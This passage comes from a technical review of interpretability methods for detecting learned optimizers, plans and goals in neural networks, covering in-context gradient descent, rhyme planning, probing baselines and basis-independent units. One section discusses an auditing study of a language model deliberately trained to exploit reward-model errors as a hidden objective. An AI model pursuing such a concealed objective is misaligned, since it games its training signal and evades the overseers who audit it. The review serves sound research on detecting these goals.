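Some of the network's behaviour is also hard to fit to any utility function the researchers have proposed. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network picks, even though the new plan is no better. They also cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Their interventions support the claim that the network searches, but they can only partly explain what it searches for.

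## Optimizers and goals located inside transformers and language models

The Sokoban network optimizes a route. Transformers may run another kind of optimization, fitting a small statistical model to the examples they have just read. Researchers proposed this to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to improve at a task by reading a few worked examples, without changing its weights.

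### Gradient descent in an attention layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how a single attention layer could do this for linear regression. The network reads N examples, each a token eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) that holds an input and its label side by side, and then a test input x. The labels follow a linear rule that differs from one sequence to the next. Gradient descent would start from a guess W₀ at the rule and reduce the average squared error by adding

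ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate.

An attention layer compares a query, made from the current token, with a key made from each example. It then adds up the examples' values, weighted by how well the keys match. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax function, which normally turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. They let the keys and queries be the x parts of the tokens and the values be the errors W₀xᵢ − yᵢ. With a scaling factor of η/N, the layer adds

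(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x) = −ΔW x

to the label part of the test token. Apart from a minus sign, which the read-out reverses, this is exactly how one step of gradient descent would change the prediction for x.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the rule is y = 3x, with W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2. One step of gradient descent gives ΔW = 1.5 and predicts 6 for x = 4, half the correct answer of 12. The attention layer multiplies each label by the product of its input and the test input, then adds the results to get 3 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 60. Multiplying this sum by η/N = 0.1 gives the same prediction of 6.

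The attention calculation can also be described as a sum of labels weighted by similarity, with no mention of optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues note its close link to kernel smoothing, which predicts from the labels of similar examples. The layer therefore has two correct descriptions, like the toy network that was both a reflex and the smallest possible search. In this construction, no activation holds the fitted rule W or the squared error, and the layer computes only the step's effect on the predictions. It is therefore doubtful that the layer represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

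The construction shows only what attention can do, so von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers on random regression tasks to find out what training produces. The trained layers had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones so well that averaging the two sets did not change the loss.

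The layer's function depends only on two products of weight matrices, so only those products need to match. Comparing them avoids any choice of axes inside the attention head. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided such a choice in the same way, by multiplying two layers' weights together. But von Oswald and colleagues had already chosen axes for the tokens by putting inputs and labels in separate coordinates. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find the directions that represent inputs and labels.

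The match was looser for larger models. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten extra parameters. Averaging the weights in the same simple way now increased the loss.

### Probing for the inner algorithm

A year later, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences produced by simple dynamical systems. They proposed that the network fits a matrix Φ that predicts each element from the one before, by reducing

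L_t(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φ s_{t′}‖²

where the sum covers the elements read so far. They call this process a mesa-optimizer.

To fit Φ, the network has to pair each element with the next one, but each input token holds only one element. Linear probes on the first layer recovered the previous element almost perfectly from the current token's activations. In later layers, probes for the next element became more accurate with depth and context length. So did probes for a "preconditioned" version of the current element, which corrects for correlations in the data. The researchers' multi-layer construction also computes this version.

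The probe for the next element is weak evidence, because any network that approaches its prediction gradually would pass it. The preconditioned input is more specific to the proposed algorithm, but a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Performance is better evidence. The errors of a seven-layer transformer fell with context length almost exactly as they did for seven steps of the constructed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well, not to imitate the transformer. In simplified networks with linear attention, they could also replace each head's 3,200 parameters with a 16-parameter expression and lose almost no accuracy.

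A linear probe works equally well in any rotated basis because its weights can be rotated to match. The probe results therefore depend on the assumption that the information is linearly encoded, but not on the choice of axes. Von Oswald and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### The dispute over pretrained language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that these networks learned only artificial tasks. Finding that a transformer can implement gradient descent, or learns to when trained on regression, may be weak evidence about a model trained on ordinary text. They looked for signs of gradient descent in one such model, LLaMA-7B.

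One of their arguments is that LLaMA's key and query matrices have far fewer entries close to zero than the 2022 construction requires. The construction's matrices have ones on part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At LLaMA's width, more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero.

This argument depends on the basis. A two-by-two matrix with a single 1 in its top left corner has three zeros, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes all four entries ½. Since rotating the residual stream need not change what a transformer computes, a language model could implement the construction exactly without any zeros. But rotation cannot change a matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it responds to. If inputs and labels are equally wide, the key matrix in the construction responds to only half of the dimensions, so comparing ranks would be a fairer test.

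Shen and colleagues' other arguments compare outputs, so they do not depend on units. Gradient descent on the average error gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's predictions changed when the researchers put eight examples in ten different orders. The predictions changed more than those of models trained on the examples with order-sensitive versions of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the same examples, adjusting either the whole model or one matrix in a middle or late layer. The fine-tuned models' ten most likely next tokens overlapped less with those from in-context learning than the tokens from two in-context runs with different orders overlapped with each other.

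This is good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA is not equivalent to fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples. It is weaker evidence against the algorithm in the 2023 study, which can also be sensitive to order. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers alternating inputs and labels, the first layer paired all neighbouring tokens, so it also paired each label with the unrelated input that followed it. Reordering the examples changes these spurious pairs and therefore the inner objective. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every part of the model that might contain an inner learner.

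It is still unclear whether large language models contain learned optimizers. *Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, but notes that tests on standard transformers have mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents linear regression as a case where a transformer may learn an optimizer. For larger language models, *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites Yin and Steinhardt's finding that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. That seems more like recognizing a familiar task than fitting a new model, though a network could do both.

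Some recent results make the hypothesis easier to satisfy but less informative. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that the effect of context in models like Llama and Gemma can be rewritten exactly as a change to the weights, and that these changes can be formulated as steps of gradient descent. A simple case shows why such a rewriting is possible. Suppose a weight matrix W receives the activation a without the context and a + δ with it. Then

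W(a + δ) = (W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The right-hand side applies altered weights to the original activation. The identity holds for any W and any δ as long as a is not zero, so it also holds in a network with random weights. As with Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps, this description fits every network, so it cannot show that a particular one contains an optimizer. The altered weights also have to be recalculated for every token.

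Researchers can deliberately build an optimizer into a language model. *MesaNet* (2025) describes language models whose layers solve a least-squares problem over the context. These models predict text about as well as ordinary transformers of the same size. A language model can therefore work well with an inner learner, but this doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one.

### Rhymes planned in advance

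The inner learner supposedly minimizes prediction error, which would make it an optimizer without a goal about the outside world. Planning in language models is closer to what agent tests are meant to detect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The model might improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme, or it might pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

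The researchers first build a replacement model, which defines the variables. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, learns to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP layers from 30 million sparsely active features. For each prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values and add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They then trace how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output, which gives an attribution graph. They prune the graph to its most important parts and sort related features by hand into groups such as "rabbit".

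The first line of one couplet described a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph for that word traced back to the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" were active at the line break, and they activated features for the candidates "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the probable last word and also changed an earlier word in the line to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break. If the features simply pushed the model to output a word, steering closer to the end of the line should also work.

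These interventions are good evidence that the features influence a plan. It is less clear whether the model searches. The graph contains two candidates, but the interventions do not show that the model scores them against each other. The planned word is also different from an objective, because the requirement to rhyme comes from the prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. Error nodes cannot be interpreted. Because the attention patterns are constants, the graph cannot show how a feature changes where the model attends. In another task, naming the opposite of "small", a crucial step worked this way and was missing from the graph.

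The interventions have limits too. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. Some experiments also needed unnaturally strong interventions. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation. This raises Grant and colleagues' concern about states that the network never reaches by itself.

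### The same question in other units

Lindsey and colleagues did not repeat the rhyme experiment in another basis. Other researchers have since looked for planned rhymes using other units, but they also studied different models, so any differences in results may come from the units or the models.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used linear probes and activation patching on three families of open models. The probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so more accurately in larger models. But when Ma and Rui copied activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

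*Where's the Plan?* compared probes at the line break with probes at later positions to check whether the line break was special. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear advantage at the line break. The smaller models may simply carry forward information about the first line's last word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered rhyme features in Qwen-3 models, which changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The study then kept the middle of each steered line and had the model finish the line without steering. If the model had written the middle to fit the new rhyme, it should have tended to finish with that rhyme, but it returned to the original nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the study used only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly. Even so, the result suggests that these models choose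 a rhyme in advance but do little to prepare for it, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku in the carrot poem.

*What's the plan?* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of units. In Gemma2 9B, steering can change the rhyme at two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. An SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to be active at both positions and inactive after the second line, when no rhyme is needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the line break does not change the rhyme, and the corresponding SAE feature is not active there. The SAE features and the steering experiments therefore agree about where each model holds the rhyme. This check is limited, because the study describes only one feature in each model and calls the SAE evidence suggestive, but few of these studies repeat a finding with a second kind of evidence in the same network.

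### A model with a known hidden objective

Nobody knows in advance what a planned rhyme or a learned goal should look like in the activations. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a goal into the model themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. They first taught the model about such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just specific habits.

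Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. They used SAEs, attacks that provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data, so their success can't be credited to SAE features alone. Behaviour and training data are useful cross-checks because they do not depend on any choice of units inside the network. But checking them does not repeat the analysis in another basis or show which activations carry the objective. Marks and colleagues later compared eight auditing techniques in a study where the investigators knew the objective.

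The model's training also makes its features harder to interpret. Since the model had learned facts about reward models, a feature for their errors could be active because the model has learned about them, whether or not it has the goal of exploiting them. The mouse that followed the lamp had the same ambiguity, since its network represented the cheese without using it. To distinguish knowledge from a goal, a researcher would have to change the feature and see whether the model's choices changed across many kinds of error. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a similar model with its training data, so outside researchers can now run such experiments with any choice of units.

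### Words as units

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define their units by what the model could put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they look for the direction in a layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They start from the average effect of a small change in the layer's activations h_ℓ on the final activations:

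J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average is over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts. The unembedding matrix W_U turns final activations into a score for each token. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, called a J-lens vector.

These units do not depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream by Q and counter-rotate the weights, the activation becomes Qh, the average effect becomes QJ_ℓQᵀ and the unembedding matrix becomes W_UQᵀ. The scores are then

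W_UQᵀ · QJ_ℓQᵀ · Qh = W_UJ_ℓh

which is what they were before. The method replaces the choice of axes with other choices, however, such as the vocabulary and the prompts. J-lens vectors outnumber the layer's dimensions, as SAE features do, and Gurnee and colleagues likewise favour combinations of few vectors, usually at most 25. They call the part of an activation that such a combination captures its J-space component. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in activations.

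To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent among the J-lens scores. They replaced the representation of soccer with that of another sport and checked whether that sport became a likely answer. They made this swap with the J-lens vectors and with each of the two parts of a separately measured concept vector, scaling all the changes to the same size.

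| Representation swapped | New item among the five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Concept vector, part inside the J-space | 59% |
| Concept vector, part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part outside the J-space holds about 93% of the concept vector's variance but has almost no effect on the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, even this small effect disappeared. Two researchers could measure the same concept in the same layer and disagree about whether it affects the model's answer, because they used different parts of the concept vector.

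J-lens vectors have an advantage in this test because they are derived from effects on the output. Each is almost by construction a steering direction, which is one of the two properties that make up a parasite feature. But nobody trained a map to link these directions to a hypothesized variable, so a parasite could not have arisen that way. "Soccer" was also prominent before any intervention, which is separate evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

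Gurnee and colleagues compared their J-lens with other methods on the same models. The logit lens, which omits the correction by J_ℓ, shows much of the same structure but less reliably, particularly in early layers. The tuned lens learns a linear map that predicts the model's final output from each layer. It tends to show the final answer early and omit intermediate steps that the J-lens displays. Someone looking for the intermediate results of a search could therefore miss them with the tuned lens. The researchers also confirmed their key results in two other Claude models.

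In a model trained to please biased reward models, much like the one in the audit, the J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". It is encouraging that two methods detected the same theme, but the words don't show that the model pursues it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a causal test of something like a value. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing these representations largely undid the improvement.

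The absence of a goal from the J-space would be much weaker evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear among the top J-lens scores. The word did appear when they asked the model to name the part of speech that would come next, although the model had used the grammatical category both times. The J-lens could likewise miss a goal that guided the model as automatically as grammar does.

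## Checks that separate a basis artefact from a real finding

The J-lens can miss a goal that the model never puts into words, and every other kind of unit has its own blind spots. Researchers therefore need checks that don't assume they picked the right units. Several exist, and each catches some errors but misses others.

### Scores that ignore the axes

One precaution is to use a score that depends only on a subspace as a whole. Let the columns of a matrix V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Copying its content from a source run into a base run gives

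h′ = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

If we rotate the axes inside the subspace, V becomes VR for some rotation R. Since (VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ, the layer ends up in the same state and the network gives the same output. DAS with rotations has this property because it copies a variable's whole block of coordinates. Von Oswald and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by comparing products of weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves.

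This check rules out artefacts of the axes within the subspace, but the subspace itself may still be wrong. A parasite feature found by a rotation occupies a single direction, so it has no axes within it to rotate and passes the check automatically. The formula also holds everything perpendicular to the subspace fixed, and in the lamp example a choice of this kind decided whether c seemed to affect the mouse.

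### Control tasks and random networks

Much of the thinking about baselines comes from an older debate about probes. Around 2019, many researchers were training these classifiers to read grammatical information from language models' activations, but it was often unclear whether a successful probe had found the information in the activations or had learned the task.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test whether a probe finds information in the network or memorizes the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. They defined a probe's selectivity as the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. In ELMo, an early language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but much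 more selective on the second.

Another baseline keeps the task but replaces the network with one that has random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did with their alignment maps. This measures how well a search can do when the network has learned nothing. It may miss a parasite feature, however, because the two directions that make up the parasite may exist only after training. Sutter and colleagues did expose one with the absurd carry rules, because they kept the trained network and changed the hypothesis.

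An agent test could use a sham goal in the same way. A researcher who finds a variable for the cheese's location could repeat the whole search, including the choice of units, for a rock that the mouse has no reason to approach. If the rock scores as well as the cheese, the original score means little. But a low score for the rock wouldn't show that the original finding is real. The mouse that follows the lamp reaches the cheese in training but not the rock, so the cheese would score higher even though the network never uses the cheese's location.

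### Limits on complexity

Researchers can also restrict the probe or the map, most often to linear functions. Pimentel and colleagues objected to this in 2020. They argued that a network computes its activations from the input sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence does. To measure that information, they said, we should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. This is a fair point about information, but an agent test is meant to show what the network uses, and a very powerful probe or map can do computation that the network doesn't do itself.

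Voita and Titov offered a compromise in the same year, which was to measure description length. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block to help encode the next:

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here K is the number of possible labels, n₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the next block's labels, given that block's activations. If the information is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the code is short. Labels that the probe has to memorize make the code long.

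Description length puts accuracy and complexity on a single scale, which Sutter and colleagues found lacking for alignment maps. Any such measure would heavily penalise the enormous look-up tables in their theorem, but it would barely penalise the simple maps behind the simplest false findings. The map that made a reflex look like a search only multiplies one coordinate by the sign of another, and the maps that produce parasite features are linear.

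### New inputs and new interventions

Testing on new inputs exposed some of the alignments with random networks but not the parasite features. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) explains why this check has a limit that more data can't remove.

Their networks take images of three handwritten digits as input. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The task is to classify whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits are close to red and low ones close to green. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answers in 26% of cases, because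 the networks had learned to use the colour.

If two hypotheses fit all our observations but disagree about a fraction r of the possible interventions, any set of predictions must be wrong about at least r/2 of the interventions under at least one of the hypotheses. More observations of the same kind won't rule out either hypothesis, so they won't lower this bound.

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore choose interventions instead of collecting more images. They start with a set of candidate descriptions of the network, find an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, run it and discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong. The procedure stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen size can separate the remaining candidates. In one set of tests, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. If the true description was among the original candidates,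 the remaining ones should predict the result of every permitted intervention to within a small tolerance, and they did in each of 1,728 runs.

If the true description is not among the candidates, the guarantee fails without warning. In three of the networks, a separate pathway bypassed the unit supposed to hold the pointer's value, so overwriting the unit had no effect on the output. But every candidate gave the unit the same role, so testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. With the largest permitted interventions, 97% of the runs that could overwrite the unit ended with a false guarantee.

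Twenty interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees. In general, if the surviving candidates are wrong about a fraction ρ of interventions, catching the error with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests. If ρ is 10%, a 95% chance of catching the error requires about 30 tests.

A researcher who asks whether a mouse wants cheese or bread could make the same mistake if both hypotheses place the goal in the same unit. Random interventions help because nobody designed them around either hypothesis. However, Khanzadeh and colleagues built their main networks with a single unit for each digit. To test a network that spreads its variables over many neurons, a researcher would first need an alignment map, and their method gives no way to tell which map to trust.

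### Removing the variable

If removing a variable doesn't make a network perform worse, the network probably didn't need that variable. Sutter and colleagues used this reasoning when they removed the supposed carry from Llama and found that the model could still add. The main complication is self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the missing variable.

McGrath and colleagues separate two ways of measuring what a part does. Its total effect is the change in the output when we overwrite the part and let everything downstream respond. Its direct effect is the change when we overwrite the part but hold everything else at its original value. They illustrate the difference with a small model in which x normally equals the input u:

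y = x + f(x, u), where f is 0 if x = u and u otherwise

With u = 5, x contributes 5 and f contributes nothing, so y is 5. If we set x to zero, f supplies the missing 5, so the total effect on y is zero, although the direct effect is −5 and x normally produces the whole output.

Their language model behaved somewhat like this when it recalled facts. After they overwrote an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost. Part of this recovery came from MLP layers that normally lower that score and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, but this model was trained without it.

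If ablating a variable has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. Measuring the direct effect too can help, because a large direct effect with a small total effect points to self-repair, where other components compensate for the ablation. But a goal variable would probably act through later layers rather than write directly to the output, so both effects could be small even if the network relies on it. Ablating the suspected backups at the same time would be a stronger test, if a researcher can find them.

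McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and left open whether networks also repair individual features. Planners may be an especially difficult case. When Bush and colleagues edited a Sokoban network's plan, the network formed a new one. A network that can do this might also replace a plan that a researcher has deleted, and unchanged behaviour would then be a sign of planning rather than evidence against it.

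### Agreement between methods

A finding is more credible if units derived in different ways support it, because the result is then unlikely to come from a quirk of one method. Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect boxes in Sokoban with either probes or individual channels. In Gemma2 9B, SAE features and steering experiments identified the same positions for a planned rhyme.

Agreement between methods is less informative if they share an assumption. A probe and a DAS search may use the same labels, and most current methods look for linear directions. In the lamp example, a probe and an SAE could both find the cheese's location because the layer encodes it, even though that variable has no effect. Comparing the effects of intervening on the units is more useful than comparing where the units are.

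Disagreement doesn't always mean that a finding is false. The Sokoban probes didn't detect the competing plans found in the channels, but the labels used to train the probes explained why, so it was reasonable to trust the channel result.

### Units taken from the weights

The checks so far test units that a researcher has already chosen. Another approach derives the units from the network's own computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes treating all of a network's weights as one long vector and splitting it into a sum of simpler vectors, each of which carries out one mechanism. A mechanism can span many neurons, use several dimensions or act on features in superposition. The original method used gradients to estimate how much each part matters, but such estimates are often poor, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced that method.

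Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the activations along v_c and writes its result along u_c. The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should matter on any one input.

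The most distinctive requirement is that ablating unimportant subcomponents, in any combination, should barely change the output. For each input, a second network gives every subcomponent an importance g_c between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiply the subcomponent by a number between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore has to stay, while one with importance 0 can be removed fully or partly. Training includes combinations of removals chosen to change the output as much as possible.

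Testing combinations of parts catches those whose effects cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both parts count as important.

The requirement also discourages the splitting seen in SAEs. If a decomposition replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one as important on each input, the output would also have to stay the same with the other copies switched on, but their combined effect would change it far too much. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of their main decomposition. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas for transcoders it grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. An agent test on these units might therefore avoid the problem in the 100-room example, where a larger dictionary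 made a goal variable disappear.

The decomposition is still only an approximation. With random partial ablations, the decomposed model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training computation. With an adversarial search for harmful ablations, the KL divergence between its outputs and the original's was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness to such ablations is not necessarily desirable.

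They argue that components with all the required properties would be strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms. This is weaker than a proof that only one set of components has those properties. The number of subcomponents could also stay the same between runs while their directions changed.

The layer from the rotation example shows how two decompositions could compete. This is a calculation from the method's stated aims, not an experiment. The layer copies two inputs, S and C, into D and N, all of them −1 or +1, and the network outputs D. There are two ways to divide up the weights:

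- One component copies S into D and another reads D. Every input needs both. A third, which copies C into N, is never needed.
- One pair of components writes and reads the combination D + N, and another pair does the same for D − N. If S = C, the difference is zero and only the first pair does anything. Otherwise the sum is zero and only the second pair does anything.

Both decompositions add up to the same weights, reproduce the output exactly and need two components per input. In both, the unneeded components can be removed in any combination. The method also penalizes components that are important on many inputs, to keep each one simple. That penalty is lower for the second decomposition, because each of its components is important on only half of the inputs. The method would therefore favour the mixed units a and b, which made one goal-directed variable look like two.

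If S and C could take any real value, almost every input would need all four mixed components, and the first decomposition would be preferred. So the preferred units depend on the data as well as the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their way of measuring simplicity is the best.

### Units taken from interactions between layers

The local interaction basis, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses directions by their effect on the next layer. The method discards directions that hardly vary or don't affect later layers. It then calculates a matrix that describes how small changes in one layer change the next, and aligns the axes with the matrix's singular vectors. Singular vectors are perpendicular directions that the matrix maps onto other perpendicular directions, scaling each by its singular value.

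Singular vectors are unique, apart from their signs, if all the singular values differ. If two are equal, we can rotate the corresponding pair of directions freely. Rotating the layer rotates the singular vectors with it, so the result doesn't depend on the original axes. In the rotation example, the output depends only on D, so using singular vectors recovers D from either basis and drops N.

A unique basis can still be unhelpful for an agent test. In the first section's toy network, the output depends only on y − x, the worth of going right minus the worth of going left. A basis chosen by its effect on the output would keep this difference and drop the two separate scores. The layer would then look like a reflex, and we could no longer describe it as a search.

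The basis also has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't give every feature in superposition its own direction. Its interactions were sparser than those of principal components in a network that does modular addition and in an image classifier, but it brought no substantial improvement in language models.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have studied a different way to pick out variables, which looks for information that several parts of a system share. In its strict form, a variable Λ is a natural latent of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

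- Once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- We can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Two natural latents of the same pair, X₁ and X₂, carry the same information. If Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) is one natural latent and Λ′ is another, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′, and so are f(X₁) and g(X₂). Both of these equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given Λ′. This is possible only if Λ is constant given Λ′, which means that Λ′ determines Λ. The same argument with the two latents swapped shows that Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

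This uniqueness result assumes that we have already chosen X₁ and X₂. In a network, they might be two groups of neurons. Rotating the axes within each group does not change the latent, but moving neurons between groups can change it. Many pairs also have no natural latent, for example when X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁ and nothing else connects them.

The definition also concerns correlations, not effects on behaviour. In the lamp example, the cheese and the lamp are always on the same side during training, so the natural latent of c and l is that shared side, which merges the variable the mouse uses with the one it ignores. Moving the lamp in some of the training data would separate them, but the researcher would first have to suspect that the lamp was a confounder.

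### Tests that leave the network closed

A researcher can avoid the internal units by changing only the environment and recording what the system does. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrate this approach in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020). In one experiment, they trained two agents to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. They trained the first in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated the correct side, and the second in mazes with every combination of floor type and reward location.

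When the floor and the reward matched, both agents found the reward about 99% of the time. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, the first agent found it about half of the time, while the second almost always did. The floor alone predicted the first agent's choice about 99% of the time. As with the lamp and the cheese, moving one independently of the other shows which one the agent follows, without any assumption about how the network represents either.

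Such tests can also support some conclusions about an agent's internals. In another maze, a tile at the start showed which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. An agent with internal memory and one without it both turned correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory did this by walking along the side of the corridor it would later turn towards. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite side, the agent with memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time, but the other did so at most 11% of the time. This shows that something inside the agent with memory carries the information from the tile, but not which units do.

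A third experiment comes closer to the question of goals. The reward was behind a door, and the agent needed a key if the door was closed. An agent trained with both open and closed doors picked up the key 99.8% of the time when the door was closed and 51.3% of the time when it was open. An agent trained only with closed doors picked it up more than 99% of the time in both cases. We can't tell from these results whether the second agent values keys for their own sake or just has a habit of picking them up.

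More experiments on the environment could narrow the possibilities, but they can't show whether a network contains an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, or which part of the network it is. A network that searches and a table that lists the same moves respond identically to every change in their inputs, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them.

The analyst still has to choose the variables. Déletang and colleagues chose to treat the floor as one, and they note that it was easy to spot in their maze but that the right variable generally won't be. Their explanations refer to things like floors and keys, never to neurons, so they are easy to understand but don't identify the internal mechanism.

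MEG is also a behavioural test when its variables are external. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it can give two almost identical policies very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that understanding the algorithm inside a network might show which variables it pursues, and that this approach might hold up better when the situation changes. In 2024 they considered that kind of understanding too immature and worked with behaviour instead.

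### Whether any verdict is free of a frame

If every check leaves some choice to the researcher, perhaps no system is an agent except relative to such choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* defends this view. It lists four conditions for agency and argues that each depends on a commitment made in advance:

- An agent has a boundary, but a system usually has several plausible ones. A person using a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick.
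- It is the source of its own actions. Whether it qualifies depends on the causal variables in the model, as Kenton and colleagues accept.
- It has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so we need a rule for which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if it must come to respond differently to the same input.

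Together these commitments make up a reference frame. The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) similarly argues that agency is partly a way of describing events while disregarding some of the physical links between them. When we say that an experimenter freely chose to compress a gas, we leave out whatever caused the choice. A fuller description would include those causes, and the apparent agent would become one more part of the mechanism.

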